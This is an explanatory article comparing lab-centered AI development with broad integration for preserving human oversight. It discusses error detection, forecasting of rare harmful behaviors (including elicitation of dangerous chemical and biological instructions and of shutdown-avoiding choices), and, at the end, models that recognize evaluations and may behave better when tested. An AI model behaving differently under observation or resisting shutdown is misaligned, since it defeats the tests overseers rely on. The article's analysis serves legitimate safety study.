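# Does broad human-AI integration or lab-centered development better preserve human oversight?

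## What are the two paths, and what counts as human oversight?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is people's ability to notice and understand what an AI system does wrong, decide what to do about it, and make a lasting correction. How well people keep that ability may depend on which of two paths leads to advanced AI. In broad integration, advanced capability grows out of AI tools and agents that many people and organizations use in their daily work and lives. In lab-centered development, a few organizations train the strongest systems and control who uses them.

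Public argument about the two paths is usually about misuse and power. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (2026), Asawa and Gonzalez describe one camp that fears what bad actors could do with the strongest models and wants tight control over who can use or build them. Another camp fears the companies more, suspecting that talk of safety, sincere or not, shields a handful of firms from competition. It supports freely downloadable models as a counterweight. Asawa and Gonzalez, both academics, accept both worries and call for well-funded public-interest institutions that work at the frontier without belonging to a lab. Oversight can fail under either camp's approach, because a company that keeps its model away from criminals can still miss mistakes that nobody outside can see, and nobody may be responsible for fixing the mistakes of a model that everyone can download.

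### Models, training, weights, agents and release

A model is a computer program whose behavior comes mainly from a very large collection of numbers rather than from rules a programmer wrote. It takes in text, images or other data and produces an output, such as an answer, code or a command to another program. The best-known models are large language models, which read and write text in small fragments called tokens.

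Training sets the numbers. The developer feeds the model huge amounts of text, compares its predictions with the real continuation, and uses an automatic procedure to adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, further training rewards the kinds of answers the developer wants. No engineer picks the individual numbers, and it is hard to tell from them what the model will do. People find most faults by watching the model work.

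These numbers are the model's weights. Anyone with a copy and enough computing hardware can run the model and can also fine-tune it, which means training it further for their own purpose. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access through a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. It can also release the model with open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot recall those copies, and Asawa and Gonzalez note that nobody can enforce safeguards on such a model after a broad release.

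An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. A chatbot drafts a reply and waits, but an agent can open the file, look up a missing record, send the reply and start on the next case, so a mistake may take effect before anyone sees it. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) announces agents that "can take on ongoing responsibilities".

Release means giving people outside the developer access to a model, and it comes in degrees. A frontier lab, which trains models at or near the highest current level of capability, can use a model for its own work before releasing it or without ever releasing it, which is called internal deployment. In a staged release, the lab gives the model to successively larger groups so that problems appear before everyone has it. Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon on October 28, 2026 only to a group of trusted cyber defenders,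 as Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. Price also limits access. Earlier that month, Google limited free users of its Gemini app to the lightest of three models and, among consumers, offered the new Gemini 4 Argon only to paying subscribers.

### What "centralized" can mean

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has proposed a spectrum that runs from "concentrated" takeoff, in which very advanced AI arrives within one organization in one country, to "distributed" takeoff, which involves many organizations and countries. The forum post *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”* is a reply to Ngo, and its argument is that a single scale mixes up three questions:

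- Who trains the models? A handful of companies or governments may produce most of the leading ones. Their share of computing power, revenue or research breakthroughs gives a rough measure.
- Who provides them? A few developers may license their models to many companies, which host them on their own servers and serve their own customers.
- Who directs what they do? At one extreme a single government or person commands every major system. At the other, billions of users each set their own tasks.

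According to the post, the answers differ because training is clearly concentrating, there is moderately strong evidence that provision is consolidating, and direction remains spread among many users. Someone can therefore be right to call AI either centralized or decentralized, depending on which of the three they mean.

The post also argues that having many people direct AI systems lowers the risk that all powerful systems come to act as a single agent with aims opposed to human ones. If many users give AI systems different goals and fine-tune them to their own preferences, the systems are less likely to share one aim. The strength of this argument depends on how much users actually direct. Someone who types a request into a chatbot picks the task, but the lab's training shapes how every copy of the model carries it out. If training left the same fault in every copy, users would still run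 into it, however much their requests differed.

Governments can also intervene, usually when a lab provides a model to users. According to Asawa and Gonzalez, by June 2026 the US government was already restricting the deployment of the frontier lab Anthropic's Mythos-class models, even with safeguards.

### Three arrangements

The three questions yield many combinations. Three of them cover most of what people propose or fear.

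| Arrangement | Who trains | Who provides | Who directs | Nearest case in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few train, few use | A few labs | The same labs, to their own staff and chosen partners | Mostly lab staff | Internal deployment |
| Few train, many use | A few labs | The labs, and firms that build on their models | Users and customers, within limits the labs set | ChatGPT, the Gemini app |
| Many train, many use | Many developers, including those who retrain open-weight models | Anyone with the hardware | Whoever runs the copy | Open-weight models |

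Today's world is mostly "few train, many use", with some of the other two, since labs run models internally before the public sees them and open-weight models circulate freely. Asawa and Gonzalez point out that training a frontier model takes data, talent and computing power on a scale increasingly out of reach, so many of the developers in the bottom row ("many train") are adapting models that far fewer organizations built.

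In their pure forms, lab-centered development is "few train, few use" and broad integration is "many train, many use". Today's arrangement falls between them, because labs control training and can cut off access, while errors turn up in ordinary workplaces and homes. The practical choice is therefore mostly about which way to move from this mixture.

### How many people and firms use AI

The question became urgent in 2026 because well over a billion people now use models that a few companies train, and because more of that use consists of agents taking action. OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users in September, up from the 900 million that CTV News reported for late February. Google's parent company, Alphabet, said in October that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. Many people presumably use both, so adding the two totals would count them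 twice. Google's models were also handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through APIs, more than four times as many as a year earlier, according to figures Rijo collected. Much of that traffic runs inside other companies' software, where the people it affects may not know which model is being used.

Many US employees use AI at work, but far fewer use it every day. As of August 2026, Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* indicator page reported that 53% used it at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% every day. Daily use reached 44% in technology and 29% in finance. About half of employees (49%) said their organization had integrated AI, but only 26% said it had communicated a clear plan for doing so. This gap matters for oversight because employees who do not know what an AI system is supposed to do will struggle to tell when it has gone wrong. In *How AI Is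 Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), frequent users report spending less time on searching and writing, while most report no change in collaboration or mental effort.

Counts of firms that use AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the US Census Bureau's business survey that put AI use at 25.0% of establishments and above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Use is also higher at large firms. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts averages up to early October of about 41% for firms with 250 or more employees and 21% to 24% for those with fewer than 50.

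The trend is harder to read. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that the share rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The Bureau then broadened its question from the production of goods and services to any business function, which immediately raised the measured share to about 18%. Only the rise from 18% to 25% compares answers to roughly the same question. Even that comparison is complicated, because on October 19, 2026 the Bureau followed an executive order and renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in the questionnaire, as Willison found.

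*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively use AI, a much higher share than the Census figure. Part of the gap probably arises because the Census asks only about the previous two weeks and includes many very small businesses. The executives averaged just 1.5 hours of AI use a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. It seems that most organizations have not yet rebuilt their work around AI and can still decide who will check it.

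### Four steps, and the authority to act

Consider an invented case. A public agency uses an agent to decide claims for a housing benefit. The agent reads each application, fetches the income records, applies the rules and sends out the decision, 10,000 times a month. When a claimant has received a one-time payment of back wages, the agent counts it as regular monthly income, finds the claimant over the limit and rejects the claim. Each month 300 people lose a benefit that the law grants them. Oversight of this agent takes four steps:

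- Notice: someone has to see that the rejections are wrong. If one claimant in ten appeals, and the 30 appeals go to 20 local offices, each office sees one or two a month, too few to look like a pattern.
- Understand: someone has to find the cause. It could lie in the model's reading of pay records, in the agency's instructions to the agent, in a mislabeled field in the income database or in the benefit rule itself.
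- Decide: someone has to choose a remedy. The agency could rewrite the instructions, send every claim with a back payment to a caseworker, or switch the agent off. It must also settle what it owes the people it has already turned away.
- Correct: someone has to make the change wherever the agent runs, reopen the old cases, and check that the fault does not return with the next version of the model.

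Each step also requires authority. A caseworker who recognizes the error is not providing oversight if they are not allowed to overturn the decision, pause the agent or demand an answer from its supplier.

Under "few train, few use", the agency sends its files to a lab, whose staff run the agent and return the decisions. The lab holds the records of all 300 rejections in one place, so one team could spot the pattern and end it with a single change, but hardly anyone outside the lab can check for it. The lab's engineers may not know that the law exempts back wages, and the claimants have no way to contact them. The agency can halt the process only if its contract gives it that right.

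Under "few train, many use", the agency rents the model through an API and writes its own instructions. Caseworkers, claimants and welfare lawyers all see the results, and the agency can add a line about back wages to its instructions the same afternoon. If the fault is in the model, only the lab can fix it at the source. Other agencies that rent the same model may be making the same mistake. This problem is called monoculture, where many users depend on the same few models and so share the same errors. The lab's fix would reach all of them, although a new version could also undo the agency's own fix.

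Understanding is the hard step here, because the agency knows the benefit rules and the lab knows the model. Asawa and Gonzalez warn that fewer and fewer people outside private labs understand how those labs build the most capable systems and what the systems can do. Outside evaluators only partly narrow this gap, because the labs still decide who gets access, what evaluators may examine and how much of the results becomes public.

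Under "many train, many use", the agency downloads an open-weight model and trains it further on its own past decisions. If it has technical staff, they can examine the model, freeze a version that works and retrain it without asking anyone. A neighboring agency's version may fail on different people, such as the self-employed, and perhaps nobody collects reports of failures from both agencies. If the fault was already in the original weights, everyone who downloaded them has to find and repair it separately.

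### Three tests for comparing the paths

One test is which path lets people detect errors while they are still small and easy to reverse. The answer depends partly on where new capability appears. Some researchers expect patchwork AGI, in which general capability arises from a network of specialized agents, none of which has it alone. A lab that tested each model separately could miss it.

Another test is whether many people have input. Caseworkers and claimants know things about back wages that an engineer does not, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, relies on a similar idea in his essay arguing for putting advanced AI in everyone's hands. But using a model does not guarantee input. A person can use one every day and have no say in how its developer trains it or whether an agency may use it to decide claims.

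The remaining test is the risk of gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. Suppose the benefits agency fixes its agent and the agent then works well for ten years. The agency stops hiring caseworkers, the experienced ones retire, and eventually nobody on the staff can decide a difficult claim by hand. The agency still has the right to overturn the agent's decisions, but no longer has anyone who can tell when to use it. Concentrating AI in a few labs could also reduce people's influence, and more directly, if the labs came to make the decisions that agencies, firms and voters make now.

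## Will advanced capability come from a few labs or from many systems in use?

New AI abilities may first appear inside a lab, whose staff can test them before release, or among agents from several companies that nobody tests together. Where they appear partly determines how early people can catch an AI system's mistakes. Researchers disagree about which is more likely, and some expect both.

### Drexler's services model

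Much of the early writing on advanced AI assumed a single artificial mind that pursues its own goals and rewrites itself to become more intelligent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed a different model, Comprehensive AI Services, in which AI systems are products that perform limited tasks, such as translating a document or designing an aircraft part. General intelligence belongs to the whole collection of services, including those that develop new services.

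The model treats AI research as a set of tasks that machines can take over one by one. Developers work out what a client wants, suggest designs, build and test a system, monitor it in use and upgrade it. Automating each task speeds up the development of better AI, which can then take over more tasks. The technology as a whole can improve faster and faster without any system modifying itself. Drexler expected fundamental new ideas to depend on people "for some time to come".

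Drexler argues that this arrangement is easier to control. A translation service may need deep knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, but its job ends when it delivers the text, so nobody has to give it long-term goals. Developers can also test a stable product at length before releasing it. Drexler also sees dangers. For example, powerful services would help criminals and make dangerous agents easier to build.

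Later arguments that advanced capability will emerge from many systems draw on Drexler's services model, but he did not predict that AI would be decentralized. He considers automated research compatible with both strong and weak centralization. Self-driving cars show a strong advantage of centralization, because a company that pools data from its whole fleet can learn from millions of miles of driving a day.

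A single large language model can now translate, write code and summarize contracts, so one lab's product supplies services that might once have needed separate systems. Businesses still narrow the model to a particular job with instructions, tools and fine-tuning. Services have multiplied much as Drexler described, but many of them run on the same model.

### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025), by five Google DeepMind researchers, applies a similar idea to today's agents. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a general-purpose system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. Most safety methods assume that one institution will build such a system and can then measure its abilities, improve it and add safeguards. The researchers think AGI may instead first appear as a patchwork of agents that cooperate on problems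 none could handle alone, as scientists do in a research institute.

The hypothesis starts from the observation that AI skills are uneven. A model may reason at doctoral level on a hard problem but fail at an easy one. Developers add to this unevenness through scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and guides it through a task. Scaffolding built around one field's methods can make an agent worse at others, so agents develop many different strengths.

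Delegation puts those strengths together. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial analysis report:

1. Agent A, the orchestrator, divides up the work and asks Agent B for data.
2. Agent B searches for market news and company filings.
3. Agent C, which specializes in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
4. Agent D writes and runs code to analyze the trends.
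5. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

In this example, the group can produce a financial analysis and no single member can.

Agents need a common way to find and instruct one another. Tomašev and colleagues point to two standards, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent protocol, and suggest that the spread of such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents. They also think a network could work without a central orchestrator if agents can discover each other's skills and borrow or buy them.

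Their economic argument is that a frontier model costs too much for most tasks. A business sorting invoices will choose something cheaper that does the job well enough. Even if frontier models become much cheaper, a specialized model may still cost slightly less. Demand would then support a large market for specialized models, and much of the progress would come from better ways of routing work among them.

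How quickly a network of AI agents develops depends on how hard it is to put agents to work. Past technologies such as electricity lowered measured productivity at first, while firms reorganized, and raised it only later. The network will stay sparse if connecting agents stays expensive, but if standards make connecting them nearly free, it could grow more complex faster than people build safeguards for it.

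The patchwork could also include people. A network of agents might set the objectives itself and hire humans for physical work or narrow expert tasks. Tomašev and colleagues would still count this as AGI in a weaker sense. Having humans in a system therefore does not guarantee human oversight, since the people doing narrow tasks may not see the whole system or have any authority over it.

### A system with no clear moment of arrival

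Evaluators can give a single model a standard set of tests and announce that it has passed. A patchwork has no obvious equivalent, because nobody submits a network for testing and its membership keeps changing. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people may not immediately recognize a patchwork AGI. Skills could accumulate slowly, or a better orchestrator could suddenly make existing agents far more capable together. They suggest watching for several signs:

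- A network routinely solves tasks that none of its agents can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general.
- The most capable groups of agents complete increasingly complex tasks.
- New collaborations produce new kinds of ability at a rising rate.
- Some agents settle into stable groups that exchange large amounts of information, which Tomašev and colleagues call "intelligence cores".
- Problem-solving ability jumps suddenly while the group gathers resources and coordinates more closely.

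If the change is continuous, there will be no threshold to watch for, so monitors will have to track growth rates. They will also need records of which agents interact. Tomašev and colleagues propose collecting these records in controlled markets for agents, where operators can log every transaction. On the open internet, a bank might see only its own agents, a model provider only the requests it receives, and a software company only the calls to its product, so any of them could miss a pattern that spans all three.

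### Intelligence as a product of groups

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue more broadly in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that intelligence has always grown through social organization, and that the next large increase will come from mixed societies of people and AI agents. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language let each generation build on the knowledge of the last. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions do things that no member fully understood. For example, a Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy.

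They see agents as a continuation of this history. An agent with a hard problem can make copies of itself, assign them different parts and combine the results. One person may direct many agents, one AI system may serve many people, and the groupings may change several times a day.

Evans and colleagues also cite experiments on two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The models' written reasoning resembled a debate among several points of view, with questions, objections and reconciliations. By strengthening this pattern, the researchers found that it helped explain the models' higher accuracy on hard problems. Other models developed more of the pattern when training rewarded only correct answers.

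These experiments suggest that argument among different viewpoints improves reasoning. They do not show that the viewpoints must come from different systems or owners, since each debate took place inside one model from one developer. A lab could use this finding to build a stronger model or to organize thousands of copies into teams. The historical comparison is also limited, because people in earlier societies had different upbringings and experiences, while copies of one model share their training and many of its faults.

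### Why capability may take decades to spread

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus less on where capability originates than on when it affects the world. They distinguish four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which use grows, and it may require changes in laws, habits and organizational structure.

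Narayanan and Kapoor expect the main economic and social effects to take decades because each stage has its own speed limit, and safety is one of those limits. They reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behavior and found that most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. More complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. A sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signals in its training data was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after they suspect sepsis.

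Organizations also change slowly. Electric power barely raised productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station opened, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor see an early version of the same lag in AI. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

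The real world also limits how fast AI can learn. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not let unsafe cars practice freely on public roads. Much of a company's knowledge is unwritten, and privacy rules may stop it from sharing the rest. Developers may have to repeat the learning process in each industry, and sometimes in each organization.

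If this account is right, labs could invent very capable models without quickly changing who runs hospitals, courts and firms. People would have years to find errors and write rules. Most of the relevant knowledge would also come from the places that use AI, which favors broad integration.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that AI is closer to social media, search and smartphones, which took years to spread, than to electricity or personal computers. It also objects that surveys of adults leave out business use through APIs. Most important for oversight, it argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions rather than the technology. An agency that takes ten years to adopt an AI system has had ten years to prepare, but the system it adopts may be far more capable than the one it prepared for.

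### The case for the labs

The argument that advanced capability will come from a few labs begins with computing power, or compute. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that over the past decade, investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year, while the amount of compute each dollar buys has grown about 1.5 times a year. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about four times a year. A developer that had to increase its spending 2.5 times a year would be spending nearly 100 times as much after five years. Few organizations can afford that, which helps explain why training is becoming more concentrated even as use spreads.

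The same trends make any fixed level of capability cheaper. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a given AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Labs can therefore keep the most capable systems while last year's capabilities become available to almost everyone. How much their lead matters depends on whether decisive abilities appear in frontier systems or in systems a few years behind.

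Labs also have each new model before their customers do, and some unreleased models have done things no public model had. In November 2026, a system running a non-public Anthropic model proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. It found the proof on the third day of a run, as The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026).

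The strongest argument that advanced capability will come from a few labs is that AI now speeds up AI research. If the best models help to build better ones, the organizations that already have them may pull further ahead. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks part of this with time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on mostly software tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. It puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at around seven months.

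In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the tasks they were assigned from its own research that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

METR tried to measure AI's effect on the overall pace of progress at Anthropic. It found, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the speedup probably comes from AI doing AI research. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according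 to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Faster research does not have to lead to runaway growth. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the feedback loop into three links. Better models must supply more research labor, that labor must increase total research effort, and that effort must produce better models. Davidson finds much stronger evidence than before for the first link. The second is less certain because researchers also need compute to run experiments. Extra labor has already roughly doubled the pace of research without hitting a compute limit, which counts against the most pessimistic economic models, but the limit could still apply later.

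A shortage of compute would slow the labs but also protect their lead. If experiments became the bottleneck, the organizations with the most hardware would keep their advantage, and a small developer could not catch up through clever agents alone.

### Which premises still hold?

One premise of the patchwork hypothesis no longer holds. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could not handle software tasks longer than three hours, and took this as a sign that individual agents were too limited to be general. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the best model METR had measured could handle tasks of about five hours. Its successor, released two and a half months after it, reached about 12 hours.

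The exact numbers are uncertain. In January METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3, but changed doubling times by less than 10%. An error of that size could put METR's highest November figure anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours, and even 12 hours is about four times the old limit.

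The financial-report example is outdated for the same reason. A single current agent with a search tool, a document reader and a place to run code could plausibly do all five steps. A company might still use separate agents to save money or time, but it would no longer need them to do the task.

The premise of uneven skills has better support. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and code, and less well where success is vague or takes years to confirm. Adding more agents with the same weakness will not fix this. Fixing it would take a differently trained system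 or a person with good judgment, which gives some support to Evans and colleagues' expectation of mixed human-AI groups.

There is strong evidence that AI is spreading slowly outside the labs. Most executives in the four-country survey had seen no effect of AI on employment or productivity at their firms. But such surveys may miss agents that work inside other software, and Google's API figures suggest that this use is growing rapidly.

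Adoption is much faster inside the labs. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. The speed limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are weakest in AI research, where a failed experiment rarely hurts anyone, computers can check many of the results, and the people who build the tools also use them. They expected AI's role in its own development to grow gradually, without a single moment of takeoff. OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months, which fits gradual growth but is far faster than the decades-long change they expect elsewhere.

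These research figures also fit parts of both theories. AI is taking over research task by task, much as Drexler described, and the best-documented cases are inside two frontier labs. The labs' case is also limited, because OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and a 27-hour time horizon means failing half the time on tasks of that length. People still have to choose research directions and recognize bad results.

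### Whose models do the agents run on?

A network can include thousands of agents and still depend on one lab. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the agents in a collective may be copies of a single base model, and they see this as an advantage because copies are less likely to work at cross-purposes. Development by a few labs and development through many systems can also overlap. For the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a startup, Physical Superintelligence, built the research system, and Anthropic supplied the model.

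In such a network, the startup controls how agents divide the work and can see where a chain of steps went wrong, but only the lab can change the model. The lab's tests may miss the new ability if it comes from how the agents work together. If it comes from the model, competitors who rent the same model may soon have it too.

Open-weight models would reduce this dependence if they were good enough. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) uses benchmark scores to place the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, about three months behind the best public closed models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, is about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) finds a wider gap in cybersecurity, of six to seven months.

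A three-month lead is larger than it sounds at the current pace of progress. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the best open-weight model would handle tasks a little over half as long as those the best closed model can handle, or about 15 hours compared with 27. This conversion is rough because Raschka's estimate comes from different tests. It also leaves out unreleased models, which would widen the gap.

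For most work, it hardly matters that open-weight models lag by a few months, so a large network could run on them outside any lab's control. The lag matters more in a contest, such as finding a software flaw before an attacker does. The supply of strong open-weight models also depends on large developers such as Moonshot and Amazon. If a handful of them stopped publishing weights, everyone else would have only the older models already released.

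### Measurements that could separate the two hypotheses

Genewein and colleagues treat larger models, collectives of agents and self-accelerating research as routes AI could follow at the same time. The useful question is then how much each contributes, which current evidence does not measure well. METR's time horizons describe individual models, and adoption surveys count users but don't measure what those users' systems can do together.

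A better experiment would give the same hard tasks and the same budget to three systems: one frontier model with tools, a team of copies of that model, and a mixed network of cheaper agents from many developers. If the mixed network did best across many fields, that would be good evidence for patchwork AGI. If the team of copies did best, coordination would matter, but the team would still depend on one lab's model. The budget has to be equal because a network that uses 50 times as much compute might do better for that reason alone.

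| What to measure | Result that favors many systems in use | Result that favors a few labs |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on hard tasks at equal cost | A mixed network beats both a frontier model and a team of its copies | The frontier model or its copies do at least as well |
| Effect of replacing a network's frontier model with an open-weight one | Performance barely changes | Performance falls sharply |
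| Where a new ability first appears | In a working network, before any single model has it | In a lab's unreleased model |
| Models behind the agents in commercial use | Many developers share the work | Two or three labs' models do most of it |

Outside researchers could run the equal-cost contest and the replacement test now with public models. To measure the share of commercial work, they would need usage figures from model providers and the companies that run agents. The date a new ability first appears is the hardest to establish, because a lab may know for months what an unreleased model can do before telling anyone.

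## Which path finds errors sooner?

People have to notice an error before they can correct it. Broad use gives a fault many more chances to appear, while lab researchers can examine each case more closely. For rare faults, we can use simple probability to roughly estimate how much each advantage helps.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a model has probability p of failing in a particular way each time someone uses it, independently of other uses. The chance of at least one failure in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is small, about 3/p uses give a 95% chance of seeing the failure.

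A lab that runs 100,000 test conversations has only about a 10% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in a million conversations. It would need to run about three million for a 95% chance. If the lab releases the model and people have 100 million conversations with it each day, the failure happens about 100 times a day.

Most of those failures will go unreported. If people recognize and report one in a thousand, the first report arrives after an average of ten days and about 1,000 failures. A single report may look like a fluke. If the lab's staff investigate only after three similar reports, they start after an average of 30 days and about 3,000 failures.

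A larger number of users shortens the wait but does not reduce the number of people affected. The average number of failures up to the first report is one divided by the share that people report, however many users there are. Three invented settings show the difference, all with the same one-in-a-million failure:

| Setting | Conversations a day | Share of failures reported | Average wait for the first report | Failures by then |
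|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, open to the public | 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 10 days | 1,000 |
| One of 100 separately run copies | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 days | 1,000 |
| A trial group that checks answers closely | 100,000 | 1 in 2 | 20 days | 2 |

The middle row shows a problem with the purest form of broad integration. If 100 organizations each run their own copy of an open-weight model with the same fault, one of them will receive a report of it roughly every ten days. But unless they share reports, each will wait nearly three years on average for its own. The trial group does much better than its size would suggest, because its members catch half of the failures they encounter.

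The one-in-a-thousand reporting rate is an assumption. Reporting rates can be low even in medicine. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies and found that the typical reporting system missed 94% of drug side effects. Most chatbot users lack the training and official forms that health workers have for reporting problems, so a much lower rate is plausible for them.

Labs can improve their odds by testing where they expect trouble. If testers find a type of request that makes the failure 1,000 times more common, about 3,000 tests give a 95% chance of seeing it. This works only for failures that someone has thought to look for.

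### Forecasting failures from small tests

A lab can also get more information out of each test. A standard safety test sends each prompt to the model once and records whether the answer was acceptable, but a prompt that gets a safe answer on the first try may get a harmful one on the 500th. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) instead estimates each prompt's elicitation probability, which is how often the prompt would produce the bad behavior if sent many times.

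Much of the risk comes from a few especially effective prompts, so the method estimates how bad the worst prompt is likely to be as the number of prompts grows:

1. Testers take a sample of, say, 1,000 prompts and estimate the elicitation probability of each.
2. They keep the ten highest values.
3. They fit a line to those values on a scale where theory predicts that the extremes will fall roughly on a straight line.
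4. They extend the line to the number of prompts they expect after release.

If each prompt's probability of failure is written as 10 to the power of −k, a smaller k means a more dangerous prompt. The method assumes that k for the worst prompt shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of prompts rises tenfold. For example, if the worst of 100 prompts fails one time in 1,000 (k = 3) and the worst of 1,000 fails one time in 100 (k = 2), each tenfold increase cuts k by a third. Testers who had seen no failure rate above 1% would then predict a rate of about 5% for the worst of 10,000 prompts (k of about 1.33) and about 13% for the worst of 100,000.

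Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across a wider set of trials. Underestimates make a model look safer than it is. The method produced them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

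They also tested a less hostile kind of use, in which businesses give a model instructions such as to act as a health assistant. Some of these instructions might make the model more likely to choose actions that increase its power or prevent its shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by 0.05 on average. However, the questions were multiple choice, and a model that picks a bad option may not act the same way in open-ended work.

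This method partly offsets the labs' disadvantage in numbers, but a factor of ten is a wide margin, and the largest forecasts covered only 1,000 times as many prompts as the test. Jones and colleagues also assume that people will send the same kinds of prompts after release as in the test. But attackers change their requests when the first ones fail, and ordinary users find new uses for a model. A provider could reduce this problem by updating the forecast from live traffic, which is possible when one company runs the model for everyone but hard when thousands of organizations run their own copies.

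### Errors that users cannot recognize

The calculation for public use depends on people recognizing errors, and many errors are not obvious. Someone who asks a model a question they can't answer themselves may not be able to tell that the reply is wrong. In the housing benefit example, a rejected claimant knows the result but may not know that the law exempts back wages. Even 100 million conversations a day will produce no reports of an error that nobody can recognize.

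Other harms are visible but have no obvious cause. An applicant who never gets an interview cannot tell whether a screening tool made a mistake or the other candidates were better. To find out, someone has to collect many applications and compare how the tool treated similar people. A lab or vendor that holds all the records, or an outside researcher with access to them, is usually better placed to do this than an individual user.

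Laboratory tests have the opposite weakness, because people can study every answer but may be asking the wrong questions. For example, Epic's sepsis tool looked accurate in the company's internal tests. More tests of the same kind would have made that result more precise without showing that they measured the wrong thing.

### When a model recognizes the test

Tests can also mislead when a model recognizes that it may be in a test, which is called evaluation awareness. If the model then behaves better, it will fail less often in the lab than in use. Suppose it fails once in a million ordinary conversations but once in a billion when it suspects a test. If it suspected a test every time, three million tests would have about a 0.3% chance of revealing the failure, compared with 95% if it behaved as it does in ordinary conversations.

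Evaluation awareness is now common in the strongest models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as its developers intend. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives this figure and reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

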